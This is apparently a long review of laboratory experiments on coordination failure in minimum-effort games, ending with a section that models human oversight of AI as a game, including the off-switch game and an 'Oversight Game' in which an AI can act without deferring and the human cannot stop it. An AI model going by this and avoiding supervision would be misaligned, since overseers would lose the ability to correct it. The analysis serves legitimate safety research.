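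Ye and colleagues propose a model in which each player believes that every other player has a highest stake they will contribute. Success at a stake of 12 shows that everyone's limit is at least 12, so players have little doubt that the others will contribute 14. They have much more doubt if the group has only succeeded at 2. When the stake jumped from 2 to 14, the share of players who contributed fell by about 15 percentage points, but the share of successful groups fell by about 40 points, because a group failed if even one person did not contribute.

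Rising stakes have a statistically clear advantage over a high stake from the start, but their advantage over a sudden jump is less certain (p = 0.06). In a supplementary experiment with 24 people, players' stated beliefs about their partners changed after successes and failures roughly as assumed in the model, though Ye and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

This experiment comes close to the strict test of path dependence that the 1990 and 1991 experiments did not provide. Ye and colleagues assigned people to the treatments at random, and all the groups had the same rules and payoffs in the last six rounds. Lasting differences between cautious and optimistic people are therefore unlikely to explain the different outcomes. Players' earlier earnings could have mattered, so the experimenters gave ten more groups a larger show-up fee and started them at the high stake. Only three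 of the ten succeeded in round 7.

The good precedent survived after the stakes stopped rising, as long as the group stayed together. The experimenters then mixed everyone into new groups of four for eight more rounds at the high stake. In the first round, 86 percent of those who had experienced rising stakes contributed, compared with 74 percent of the others. The difference disappeared by the second round. People had apparently learned what to expect from their old partners, and they quickly revised those expectations when new partners did not contribute.

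Romero (2015) varied the cost of effort instead of the stake. His results, as Ye and colleagues describe them, also show path dependence, since groups coordinated better when the cost had risen to a given level than when it had fallen to that level.

### Growing the group slowly

A group can also start with few members. In 1994 Marc Knez and Colin Camerer had groups of three play a minimum-effort game and then merged them into groups of six. The merged groups usually did worse than the small ones had.

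A merger is difficult because each player has to rely on several strangers at once. Suppose the members of a successful trio are sure of each other and think each newcomer will choose 7 with probability 0.75. If one newcomer joins, the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is 0.75, which is above the threshold of one half that makes 7 the better choice under the 1990 payoffs. If three join at once, the chance is 0.75³, or about 0.42, which is below the threshold.

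Roberto Weber (2006) avoided this problem by starting with pairs and adding members gradually until there were 12. The newcomers knew how the group had played before they joined. Ye and colleagues report better coordination in groups that grew gradually than in groups that were large from the start.

A newcomer who has seen the group choose 7 has a reason to expect 7 again, and the existing members can trust the newcomer more if they know what the newcomer has seen. Someone who joins without that information brings expectations from elsewhere, and one such person can lower the minimum for everyone.

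### Fees and auctions

The 1993 auction for places in the median game brought all eight groups to effort 7. The price helped players predict each other's effort. Someone who has paid $1.15 for a place will lose money in any equilibrium below effort 6, so players who know the price can expect each other to aim for 6 or 7.

An auction also selects optimists. Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer (1996) instead charged a fixed price to play the median game. Blume and Ortmann (2007) report in *The effects of costless pre-play communication* that players who paid this price also reached the best equilibrium.

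Blume and Ortmann see two possible reasons: forward induction, as in the auction, and loss avoidance, in which players stay away from equilibria where everyone would lose money and expect the others to do the same. Loss avoidance could work even if the fee were compulsory, because the fee changes which equilibria leave players with a loss, and that may be enough to change what they expect. Under standard theory, a compulsory fee should make no difference, since it takes the same amount from every payoff and leaves each player's best reply unchanged.

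Both experiments used the median game. A fee would have to do more in a minimum-effort game, because players would need to believe it had influenced every member of the group.

Better coordination also may not leave the players better off. If bidding drives the price of a place in the game up to $1.25, a player in the best equilibrium keeps 5 cents a round, less than the 70 cents a player earns in the worst equilibrium when there is no fee.

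### Competition between groups

Bornstein and colleagues had pairs of seven-student groups compete over ten rounds, using the 1990 payoffs. The group with the higher minimum earned the usual payoffs and the other group earned nothing. If the minimums were equal, everyone earned half the usual payoffs. In a milder version, both groups earned the usual payoffs and each member of the winning group received a bonus of 100 points. In a tie, everyone received a bonus of 50.

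| Treatment | Groups | Average effort in round 1 | Average effort in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competition | 6 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| No competition, other group's minimum announced | 12 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Bonus for the winning group | 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Losing group earns nothing | 12 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

Competition changed what people did after a bad round. When losers earned nothing, a group's minimum rose after 51 percent of its losses. In groups that only heard about another group's minimum, their own minimum rose after 20 percent of the rounds in which they had done worse. The first choices were almost identical, so competition did not make people more optimistic at the beginning.

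Members of a losing group earn nothing whatever they choose, so a player who expects to lose can raise effort without losing money. In one pair of groups, everyone in the first group chose 7 from the fourth round on. In the second group, six of the seven members also chose 7 in each of the last five rounds, although the seventh never went above 6. In an ordinary minimum-effort game, those six would have paid for wasted effort and would probably have lowered their choices.

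Still, competition often failed to bring a whole group to the highest effort level. In the last round, all seven members chose 7 in only three of the 12 groups that played for everything or nothing. The evidence for the bonus is weaker. Groups competing for it had higher average effort than groups without competition, but the difference was significant only at a lenient level, and the difference between the final minimums was not significant.

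In the harsher version, if both groups reach effort 7, they tie and each player earns 65 points, which is less than the 70 each would earn in the ordinary game if everyone chose 1. The same tie earns each player 180 points in the version with a bonus.

The competition ran from the first round to the last, so the experiment cannot show whether groups would have kept their higher effort if it had stopped, or whether competition could have raised effort in a group that had already settled at 1.

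### Messages and commitments

In 1992, Russell Cooper and his co-authors tested whether players in their two-player stag hunt could reassure each other by sending messages before they chose. Blume and Ortmann report that messages from one player made the better equilibrium somewhat more common, while messages from both players guaranteed it. Later experimenters found stronger effects in some designs and weaker ones in others.

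Such messages might not help, because a player can promise 7 and then choose 1. Theorists have proposed two tests of whether a promise is credible. One is whether the message is self-committing, meaning that a sender who expects the others to believe it has a reason to carry it out. A promise to choose 7 passes this test, since 7 is the best reply when everyone else chooses 7.

Robert Aumann proposed a stricter test. A message is self-signalling if the sender wants the others to believe it only when it is true. A promise to choose 7 fails this test because a player who secretly plans to choose 3 also wants the others to choose high numbers, which makes a minimum below 3 less likely. The listeners could therefore discount the promise, since the sender would have made it either way.

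Blume and Ortmann tested messages in groups of nine, who played eight rounds. For the minimum-effort game, they used the 1990 payoffs. Eight groups could send messages and four could not. Before each round, every player in the groups with messages sent a number from 1 to 7, and everyone then saw how many players had sent each number. Messages helped the groups reach the best equilibrium. Players often did what they had announced, even though the announcements were not unanimous.

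The format probably helped, because players saw the lowest announcement as well as the most common one. But the groups could send messages before every round, so the experiment did not test whether they would have kept succeeding without messages. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015), in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, note that in other experiments the effect of messages depended on how clear they were and how much they cost to send.

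Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, tried to make promises more reliable by asking people to sign an oath to tell the truth before they exchanged messages in a classic coordination game. Coordination increased by nearly 50 percent, and the messages became more truthful.

Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, let players of a minimum-effort game gradually commit to what they said while they were still communicating. In theory, this leaves the best equilibrium as the only outcome. In the experiment, players earned more and coordinated more efficiently than with several kinds of non-binding communication.

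A simpler case shows why commitment can have this effect. Suppose three players publicly commit to an effort, one after another. If the first two have committed to 7, the last does best by choosing 7 too. The second player can foresee this and will choose 7 if the first has done so. The first player can therefore commit to 7 without much risk, trusting only that the other two understand their own interests. Nobody has to guess what the others think about each other. Dong and colleagues cite an experiment by Weber, Camerer and Knez in which players were more likely to reach a high effort when they all moved in turn.

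Letting players watch each other's choices in real time can also help groups reach a good equilibrium. In *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game* (Deck and Nikiforakis, 2012), almost all groups reached the best equilibrium when every member could watch all the others. When players were arranged in a circle and could watch only their immediate neighbours, they did no better than players who could not watch anyone. A player who sees two neighbours choosing the highest effort still doesn't know whether somebody elsewhere in the circle is choosing less.

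Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, suggest that players could use computer programs on a blockchain to commit to matching the lowest effort among the others. A player with this commitment never exerts more effort than the minimum, which removes the usual risk of aiming high. But if everyone makes the same commitment, everyone choosing 1 and everyone choosing 7 both satisfy it. In the theory, players reach 7 because each judges a set of commitments by the best outcome consistent with it. In practice, someone would have to program the system to pick the highest such outcome. Gudmundsson and Hougaard do not test the proposal on people.

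### Leaders before and after a failure

To study recovery, experimenters first need groups that reliably fail. Brandts and Cooper (2006) designed a game for this purpose. Four players, whom the instructions call employees of a firm, choose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. Each earns, in points:

payoff = 200 + 6 × (lowest effort in the group) − 5 × (own effort)

Each player earns 240 points if everyone chooses 40 and 200 if everyone chooses 0, but a player who chooses 40 while someone else chooses 0 earns nothing. Choosing 40 instead of 0 can therefore gain 40 points or lose 200, so it raises expected earnings only if the chance that all three others choose 40 is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. If the others choose independently, the player has to be 94 percent sure that each of them will choose 40. With the 1990 payoffs, players need to be this sure of each other when the group has about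 12 members.

Dong and colleagues used this game to compare preventing a failure with recovering from one. Their groups of four stayed together for 20 rounds. Some groups had a leader for only the first ten rounds, and others for only the last ten. The experimenters picked the leaders at random. In about half of the groups, the leader suggested an effort before everyone chose. In the rest, the leader chose first and the others saw that choice.

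| Situation | Groups with a minimum above 0 after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| No leader, first ten rounds | 3 of 35 |
| Leader from the start | 9 of 28 |
| Leader after ten rounds without one | 3 of 30 |

The three groups in the last row had avoided failure before they got a leader, and they stayed at the same effort afterwards. None of the 27 groups that had fallen to 0 before getting a leader had made a lasting recovery by round 20. Having a leader from the start helped somewhat, although about two thirds of those groups also failed.

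The late leaders had a brief effect. In the first round with a leader, 48 of the 108 people in the failed groups raised their effort. But a group's minimum rises above 0 only if everyone at 0 raises their effort in the same round. If each of four people has a 48 in 108 chance of raising their effort, all four will do so about 4 percent of the time. Most of those who tried lost points and soon lowered their effort again.

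In this game, a player who chooses 40 when the minimum is 0 loses 200 points and needs five rounds with everyone at 40 to earn them back. A player who does this twice in a block of ten rounds cannot recover the loss within the block, even if everyone chooses 40 in the other eight rounds.

Dong and colleagues also asked followers what they would do for every possible suggestion or choice by the leader. Most either matched the leader or chose 0 whatever the leader did. In the groups that had first played without a leader, about 30 percent of followers would have chosen 0 in the first round with a leader, even if the leader had suggested 40. By the tenth round, about 75 percent would have.

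If 30 percent of followers refuse, the chance that none of three random followers refuses is 34 percent. A leader would need that chance to be above 83 percent to expect to gain by choosing 40, which means the share of refusers would have to be below about 6 percent. Even in groups with a leader from the start, effort 0 gave both leaders and followers the highest expected payoff.

When a leader moves first, the followers know what the leader has done, so each follower has to rely on two people instead of three. The confidence a follower needs in each of those people falls only from 94 to 91 percent, which may explain why leading by example did not clearly outperform suggestions.

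Some leaders also undermined their own suggestions. In the first round, six of the 14 leaders who made suggestions from the start chose a different effort from the one they had just suggested. The average suggestion was 30, but the leaders' own average effort was 21.

Good starts under a leader often did not last after the leader's role ended. Nine groups had a minimum above 0 at that point, but only six did in the next round and five by round 20. Their members may have trusted each other partly because they all heard or saw the same leader, and the end of that role gave them a new reason for doubt.

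The leaders who failed had no special authority and could communicate only a single number, so these results don't show that leaders are useless in general. Dong and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Weber and co-authors in which a leader spoke to a large group once, after two rounds, also without success. But they cite later work by Brandts, Cooper and Weber with the same four-player game, in which leaders who could write freely did raise effort.

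### Managers' messages

In Brandts and Cooper's *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay* (2007), a manager tried to lead employees out of coordination failure through messages and higher pay. Messages were more effective than changes in pay. Managers did best with simple messages in which they asked for a specific high effort, pointed out that everyone would benefit from it, and implied that the employees were well paid.

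Followers who receive only a bare suggestion of 40, as in Dong and colleagues' experiment, learn what the leader would like but have little reason to think that the most reluctant member will go along. Explaining the shared benefit gives every employee a reason to comply and to expect that the others will. This may explain part of the difference between the two experiments, but the managers could also change pay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the messages.

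### Raising pay and then cutting it

In a 2006 experiment, Brandts and Cooper tested the effect of pay without messages from a manager. Groups typically settled at an inefficient effort level, and the experimenters then increased the reward for a higher minimum. This improved coordination, but large increases worked no better than small ones.

That is surprising if the reward matters only through the threshold b/a. The next table shows how the threshold in the four-player game would change with the value of a unit of the minimum if each unit of effort still cost 5 points.

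| Value of a unit of the minimum | Required chance that all three others match | Required confidence in each of them |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 94% |
| 8 | 63% | 85% |
| 10 | 50% | 79% |
| 14 | 36% | 71% |

By this calculation, a larger increase should help more, because it makes high effort worthwhile even for players who are more pessimistic. The results suggest that the change itself mattered. When everyone learns of an increase at the same time, they all have a reason to try again in the same round, and each player can expect the others to recognize this. A small increase may do this as well as a large one. Starting a new block of rounds has less effect on its own. In Dong and colleagues' groups without a leader, effort rose only slightly and briefly when the second block began.

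Once higher pay had raised a group's effort, later pay cuts had little effect on its choices. In the 1990 experiment, by contrast, groups that reached high effort when it was free did not sustain it once the cost returned. Those groups were several times larger, which could explain the difference on its own. But Brandts and Cooper's players had also seen even the least cooperative member of their group choose a higher effort when it was costly.

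## Since 2003: the dispute over how common coordination failure is

By the early 2000s, economists had reproduced the fall to the lowest effort many times and found several ways to prevent it, but they disagreed about how common coordination failure was. In his 2003 book on behavioral game theory, Colin Camerer listed "Coordination failure is common" among the field's basic results. Devetag and Ortmann quoted him at the start of their survey, but in the working-paper version they concluded that coordination failure is probably "the exception rather than the rule", both in the laboratory and outside it.

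### The two arguments

Camerer's conclusion fits the results well when experimenters add nothing to the game. In the last round of the early experiments, effort averaged about 1.5 in groups of six, 2.1 in groups of nine and 1.7 in groups of 14 to 16. Camerer also thought many workplaces have the structure of this game. One of his examples is an airport, where several ground crews prepare an aircraft and it cannot leave until the slowest crew finishes.

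Devetag and Ortmann replied that the early experiments combined many features that make coordination hard, including large groups, costly effort, few effort levels, few rounds and little feedback. They reviewed experiments that relaxed these conditions and found that effort usually rose.

They also argued that the changes made the games more realistic. People outside the laboratory can often talk to each other, watch each other and meet again. In the first round of a stag-hunt experiment by Clark and Sefton, before players had learned anything about each other, 60 percent of those who knew they would keep the same partner chose the risky action, compared with 30 percent of those who would change partners.

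Devetag and Ortmann were most impressed by an experiment that Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio published in 2000. Groups of eight played 75 stag hunts in changing pairs. The stag always paid 1 if both players chose it, but the safe choice paid a new random amount between 0 and 1 each time. The experimenters also shuffled the action labels, so players could not simply repeat an earlier choice.

| Value of the safe choice | Chose stag in the first ten games | Chose stag in the last ten games |
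|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 85% | almost 100% |
| Above 0.5 | 65% | about 90% |

Most players went for the stag even when the safe choice was worth more than 0.5 and was therefore risk-dominant. Real situations rarely repeat exactly, so this design may be closer to ordinary life than ten rounds of one fixed game. However, the stag was risk-dominant in about half of the games, and players may have learned from these easy games to expect the stag in the harder ones. In the later experiment by Dal Bó and his co-authors, people also played a mixture of easy and hard stag hunts, but with a new partner each time. Most of them gave up on the stag in the hard games, so variety alone is not enough to make players coordinate on it.

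The survey shows that people can avoid coordination failure, but not that failure is rare. Estimating how often it happens would require knowing how often real groups can talk, watch each other or choose their size. Devetag and Ortmann acknowledge that experimenters had hardly tried to match their games to real-world data, and that a review of existing experiments cannot settle how common failure is. Experimenters also tend to add features they expect to help, so their treatments will include more successes than a random sample of situations would.

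The complaint about the 1990 design is fair about group size but less convincing about the cost of effort, which was half the value of a unit of the minimum. Brandts and Cooper later set that ratio at five sixths, and their groups reliably failed to coordinate with only four members.

### More rounds and more information

Ten rounds may be too few for a group to recover from a poor start. In 1998, Berninghaus and Ehrhart had groups of eight play for 10, 30 or 90 rounds, with lower payoffs per round in the longer games so that the total stayed the same. One of six groups reached the best equilibrium in the 10-round games, three of six in the 30-round games and five of six in the 90-round games.

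These players had more rounds but also less to lose in each one, so either difference could have helped them. Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, separated the two explanations with 312 people in Copenhagen. Groups of four played 10 or 50 rounds, with payoffs per round either low or five times as high.

Neither playing more rounds nor raising the stakes made a difference. Three of 38 groups were at the best equilibrium after 10 rounds, and four of 40 were there after 50. Four of 36 groups reached it with low stakes, and three of 42 with high stakes. An effect as big as the one in 1998 would very probably have shown up in an experiment this large.

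First choices were similar in the two experiments. The players differed in how they reacted to the previous round, as Gärtner and colleagues show:

| Reaction to the last round | Berninghaus and Ehrhart | Gärtner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Players at the minimum who then raised their effort | 48–68% | 8–24% |
| Players above the minimum who then lowered their effort | 21–43% | 51–71% |

The second row partly reflects success, because the count of players above the minimum includes members of groups that had already reached effort 7. The first row is more revealing, since extra rounds help only if people keep trying higher efforts. Suppose all members of a group are at the same low effort, and each independently tries a higher one with a fixed probability. With four people and a 20 percent chance each, the minimum has only an 8 percent chance of rising even once in 50 rounds. With eight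 people and a 60 percent chance each, it has a 78 percent chance of rising at least once in 90 rounds.

It is unclear why the players in 1998 tried so much more often. In Copenhagen, a unit of effort cost two thirds of what a unit of the minimum was worth, so a player had to be about 87 percent sure that each of the other three would match a higher effort. In 1998, players could also revise a choice until the time ran out, and the computer repeated their last choice if they did nothing, which would have kept some high efforts in place. The 1998 result is weak evidence that long play prevents failure, because it comes from 18 groups and the closest later test did not reproduce it.

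Leng and co-authors went further in 2018 by letting players change their effort every 0.3 seconds. Each group stayed together for ten 60-second games, and players earned money continuously. Gärtner and colleagues report that these groups coordinated no better than groups that chose once per round. Players made most of their large changes at the start of each game, so in practice they had about ten opportunities to move together rather than 2,000.

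Better information does not reliably prevent coordination failure either. Devetag and Ortmann judged that showing players everyone's choices helps mainly in small groups. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) gave players the complete history of every member's choices for 30 rounds, with the 1990 payoffs. Three of their eight ordinary groups of eight reached effort 7 for a time, while four fell quickly towards 1. In all three ordinary groups of 24, the minimum was 1 in every round.

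### Choosing partners

In other groups, Riedl and colleagues let players choose both an effort and the members they wanted as partners in each round. Two players became partners only if each had named the other. A player's payoff depended on the lowest effort among the player and their partners, and the experimenters scaled it down in proportion to the number of members who were not partners.

Suppose seven members of a group of eight choose 7 and the eighth chooses 1. In the ordinary game, each of the seven earns 10 points and can avoid another loss only by lowering their effort. If all seven drop the eighth member, each still has six of the seven possible partners and earns six sevenths of 130, or about 111 points. The eighth member earns nothing.

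| | Groups of 8, ordinary game | Groups of 8, partner choice | Groups of 24, ordinary game | Groups of 24, partner choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Average effort | 4.0 | 6.9 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Average minimum | 2.9 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Group's earnings per round, in points | 630 | 913 | 1,493 | 2,444 |

With partner choice, earnings were about 45 percent higher in the groups of eight and 64 percent higher in the groups of 24. In nine of the ten groups of eight, the minimum effort reached 7 within the first ten rounds. The larger groups did almost as well, although one person in one of them kept returning to lower efforts.

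Players rarely dropped partners who had worked at least as hard as they had (less than 1 percent of the time), but they dropped their lowest-effort partner 39 percent of the time. About 72 percent of these dropped partners then raised their effort, and most still wanted to interact with the player who had dropped them. By the ninth round, at least 94 percent of possible partnerships were active. The groups therefore ended with nearly everyone included and working at the highest level, which is the best equilibrium of the ordinary game.

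In about half of the cases, people who dropped a partner lost money in the short run. For example, if two members choose 6 and the other six choose 7, a player who drops both of them earns 93 points instead of 110. Players who lost money this way were in effect giving up earnings to teach someone else, much like the patient players in the fixed pairs of 1990. In six of the ten groups of eight, at least one player cut their effort in the last few rounds, when exclusion could no longer do them much harm.

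The result also counts against one of the theories based on rare mistakes. Riedl and colleagues calculated that, under this theory, everyone should interact with everyone else at the lowest effort in the long run, with or without partner choice. The theory assumes that people respond only to the last round, so it excludes players who accept a loss now to change someone's behavior later.

The effect seems fairly dependable in the laboratory, since Croson and co-authors also found in 2015 that the power to exclude people made groups much more efficient. But a player in these games could drop one person and keep everyone else. Riedl and colleagues point out that someone with a bad neighbor can usually escape only by moving and losing the good neighbors too.

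Partner choice supports Devetag and Ortmann's view of the world outside the laboratory, where co-authors, firms and trading partners can often leave each other. It also makes the threat of exclusion harder to observe, because once everyone works hard to avoid being excluded, nobody is, and an observer sees only a group that coordinates well.

### Agreements that need everyone's consent

Some groups cannot expel anyone. Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025), in *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, tested a weak voluntary institution that does not depend on exclusion. Groups of eight first played ten ordinary rounds with the 1990 payoffs. In each of the next ten rounds, they could form an institution in three steps:

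1. Each player announced whether they wanted to join.
2. Those who wanted to join saw how many others did, and then had to confirm. If even one of them refused, no institution formed.
3. Each member proposed an effort, and all members then made the lowest effort proposed. Anyone outside the institution chose separately.

Everyone's payoff still depended on the lowest effort in the whole group, so an outsider who chose a low effort could reduce the members' payoffs. If all eight joined, though, proposing 7 could never earn a member less than proposing a lower number, because nobody would have to work harder than the lowest proposal. The smart contracts that Gudmundsson and Hougaard suggested rely on a similar commitment.

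In the nine groups with this option, players started an institution in all 90 rounds and confirmed it in 80, and 41 of the confirmed institutions included all eight players. Effort was significantly higher than in groups without the option, and it stopped falling. But the average minimum effort under a full institution was 5.6, not 7, and full institutions became less common over time.

A rule that adopts the lowest proposal protects members from wasted effort, but one cautious or careless member still decides the outcome. If each of eight members proposes less than 7 one time in ten, all eight propose 7 in only 43 percent of rounds. Members heard only the lowest proposal, so they could not tell who had made it, and they had no way to put pressure on that person. In the partner-choice experiment, by contrast, low performers lost money until they improved.

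Caparrós and colleagues repeated the experiment with harsher payoffs, under which anyone who chose above the minimum earned nothing. Players then almost never confirmed an institution unless all eight had joined. Average effort was again higher than in the comparison groups, but the difference was not significant, partly because one group without institutions chose 7 in all 20 rounds.

### Who depends on whom

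In the ordinary game, every member depends on every other member, but this is not true in many organizations. For example, a worker at the end of a production line depends on the people earlier in the line, but they may not depend on that worker.

In 2017, experimenters in Sydney studied this difference with a network minimum game, in which a player's payoff depended on their own effort and on the lowest effort among certain other players. Each group played ten rounds, and players saw everybody's choices after each round. Each unit of effort again cost a player two thirds of what a one-unit increase in the minimum was worth.

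In the one-way networks, the first player depended on nobody, so did best by choosing 7. The second player could count on the first to see this, the third could count on the first two, and so on. The experimenters compared these networks with otherwise identical ones in which the first player also depended on the last, forming a loop.

| Six players | Average effort in round 10, one-way | Average effort in round 10, with a loop |
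|---|---|---|
| Each depends on the player before | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Each depends on all players before | 6.7 | 2.1 |

Adding a single link turned the most successful six-player network into the least successful. Without a loop, a doubtful player affects only those further along the network. The added link creates a loop, so the others' lower efforts eventually give the doubtful player a reason to go lower still. This effect was strongest in the dense network because each doubtful player influenced more people at once.

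The experimenters also varied the size of the simple loops, in which each player depends on one other player. Average effort in the last round was between 4.1 and 4.9 in loops of two, three, four and six players, and did not differ significantly between sizes. Large groups in the ordinary game therefore probably fail because each member relies on many people, not simply because the group is large. In two dense one-way groups of 12, every member chose 7 in the last round, which also supports this explanation, but two groups is a very small sample.

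### Dividing the proceeds afterwards

Most versions of the game assume that everyone benefits equally from the group's minimum. In *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games* (2025), Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis let players negotiate their shares instead. Each player in a group of five contributed up to 60 tokens, and the group's fund was ten times the lowest contribution. A randomly chosen member then proposed how to divide the fund, and the proposal passed if at least three members voted for it. Players joined a new random group after every game.

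Suppose all five players have contributed 30 tokens. The fund is 300, and with equal shares each player ends with 90 tokens. If one player contributes 31 instead, the fund stays at 300 and that player ends with 89. If shares are proportional to contributions, that player receives about 61.6 tokens from the fund and ends with 90.6. A player then gains by contributing more than the minimum even if nobody else does, so a group has no reason to stay at a middling level.

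Players who contributed more generally received more of the fund, though not in exact proportion. Contributions stayed high over the ten games, but fell towards the lowest level in groups that had to share equally. They also fell when players bargained without seeing individual contributions, so bargaining kept contributions high only when players could tell whom to reward.

Baranski and colleagues found that the choice of proposer also mattered. High contributors usually offered more to players who had contributed more, while low contributors tried to keep larger shares for themselves. When players could endorse each other as proposers, efficiency rose in sessions where they favored high contributors and fell in the others.

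### Different people, and a shared identity

Results may also depend on who takes part. Riedl and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Engelmann and Normann in which Danish participants were unusually likely to reach efficient equilibria in groups of up to six, but results were mixed in groups of nine. Gärtner and colleagues chose a high cost of effort partly because they expected their participants in Copenhagen to coordinate easily.

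Gärtner and colleagues confirmed only half of the earlier finding. Danes made higher first choices than other participants, but groups with more Danes did not end at a higher effort. The difference in first choices also shrank and was no longer significant once they controlled for traits such as trust.

The only significant predictor of a group's final minimum was its members' average score on a cognitive reflection test, a short set of problems whose obvious answers are wrong. Because the experimenters examined more than a dozen characteristics, this result needs a separate test.

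Chen and Chen reported in 2011 that randomly matched pairs chose close to the best effort level when the experimenters had first given them a shared group identity. In 2016, Camerer and a large team repeated 18 laboratory experiments from leading economics journals, including this one, and did not reproduce its effect. The fall in effort in ordinary groups has replicated much more reliably, and later experimenters have found it in Copenhagen, Maastricht and Innsbruck.

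### Which conditions matter

Camerer's statement holds up well for groups of four or more who all depend on each other and can neither talk nor exclude anyone. In Copenhagen, 71 of 78 such groups, each with only four members, missed the best equilibrium. Devetag and Ortmann were right that changes to the game can prevent most of these failures, but changing whom people depend on and how they share the gains has worked more reliably than adding rounds or giving fuller information. Laboratory experiments cannot show how many real groups already have the helpful conditions in this table.

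| Feature | Effect on effort | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More people who all depend on each other | lowers it | strong, from many laboratories |
| Higher cost of effort | lowers it | strong in pairs and groups of three |
| Payoffs set by the median instead of the minimum | prevents the fall | fairly strong, though early comparisons also changed the cost of a miss |
| The same partner throughout | raises it in pairs | good for pairs, but not enough for most larger groups |
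| Messages before play | usually raise it | good, but content and format matter |
| Gradual growth of the group | raises it | moderate, from few experiments |
| Temporary bonuses | raise it, often lastingly | moderate, mainly from groups of four |
| More rounds | unclear | conflicting, with the larger experiment finding no effect |
| Very frequent revision | little or none | limited, from one experiment |
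| Seeing everyone's past choices | small and uncertain | mixed, and weakest for large groups |
| Free choice of partners | raises it strongly | good in the laboratory, if players can drop individuals |
| Voluntary institution with unanimous consent | raises it, but not to the maximum | moderate, from one experiment with two sets of payoffs |
| One-way dependence instead of loops | raises it strongly | large effect, but from one experiment |
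| Bargaining over shares | raises it if contributions are visible | promising, from one recent set of experiments |
| Danish participants | raises first choices, final effect unclear | conflicting |
| Shared group identity | unclear | weak, after a failed replication |

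## Since 2017: human oversight of an AI system as a game with two equilibria

In most of the experiments so far, the players were people with the same choices and payoffs. AI safety researchers have proposed related games with two unequal players, an AI system that can accept or avoid supervision and a human who can provide or withhold it. In the closest of these games, supervision prevents harm only if both sides take part, so each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

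### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors presented at a conference in 2017, is an early model of human oversight. A robot is considering an action but is unsure how much the human would value it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off, which is worth zero.

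Suppose the robot's action is worth 40 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. A human who knows the true value will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 24 on average. The robot therefore gains by leaving its off switch working, as long as it is uncertain about the human's wishes and the human chooses reasonably well.

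*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the off-switch game as a sequential game in which the robot moves first. The human responds knowing that the robot has waited, and the robot can count on a response. Neither has to guess whether the other will take part, so the model has no coordination problem of the kind found in a minimum-effort game.

### The Oversight Game

That problem appears when the human may not be watching. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an AI system that proposes an action at each step of a task. The system either carries out the action alone ("play") or defers to the human ("ask"). At the same moment, the human chooses whether to let the system proceed ("trust") or check it ("oversee").

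| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | proposed action goes ahead | proposed action goes ahead |
| **AI asks** | proposed action goes ahead | human can replace the action or shut the system down |

The human cannot stop an AI that plays instead of deferring. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible, so safety depends on the AI's willingness to defer. The human and the AI choose simultaneously because people cannot watch every decision in real time. If the human always oversees and can only approve an action or shut the system down, the game has the same moves as the off-switch game.

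In their main version, both players receive the same reward at each step:

shared reward = − (penalty, if the action carried out is unsafe) − (cost of asking, if the AI asks) − (cost of overseeing, if the human oversees)

To use this reward, a designer has to specify which actions are unsafe but doesn't need to know the goal the AI was originally trained on.

### The alignment theorem

Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, an AI that gains by becoming more autonomous cannot make the human worse off. The first condition is that the game has a potential, the single function that tracks each player's gains from changing only their own choices. In a game with many steps, this means that each player's value, or expected total reward, has two parts:

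AI's value = potential + a term that depends only on the human's policy

human's value = potential + a term that depends only on the AI's policy

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The second condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that the human's extra term does not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing. It rules out a human who benefits from the questions themselves.

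To prove this, suppose the AI switches from asking to playing in one state while the human's policy stays the same. The AI's extra term doesn't change, so if the AI's value doesn't fall, neither does the potential. The human's value changes by the same amount as the potential, plus the change in the human's extra term, which can't be negative under the second condition. So the human's value doesn't fall either.

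A shared reward satisfies both conditions, but the theorem then adds very little, since anything that helps one player also helps the other. Overman and Bayati also show that the ask-burden assumption can hold when the players' rewards differ, if the human's only correction is to shut the system down. That argument requires the human to value the outcome of going ahead at least as much as the AI does, so it excludes the important case in which the AI has more to gain from an action than the human does.

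### Two experiments

The first experiment used a gridworld, a simple simulated map on which an agent moves from square to square. Overman and Bayati trained an agent to reach a goal, then added lava at three places on its usual route. They left the agent's original training unchanged and trained two separate policies, one to decide when the agent should ask and one to play the human. When the agent asked and the simulated human oversaw, the program picked a random move that avoided the lava. The overseer only had to recognise danger, not know the way to the goal.

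The second experiment used 144 tasks based on ToolEmu, a collection of scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. In one task, a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock but doesn't say when their access should end. One copy of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the AI, and another copy played the human. The two copies were separately trained further on 114 of the tasks and tested on the other 30.

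| | Gridworld | Tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of asking and of overseeing | 0.1 each | 3 each |
| Penalty for harm | 50 | 18 to 50, with a probability of 0.7 to 0.95 |
| Asking and overseeing at the start | about 50% of steps | about 85% in risky states, 40–50% in safe ones |
| Asking and overseeing at the end | about 28% of steps | over 99% in risky states, under 4% in safe ones |

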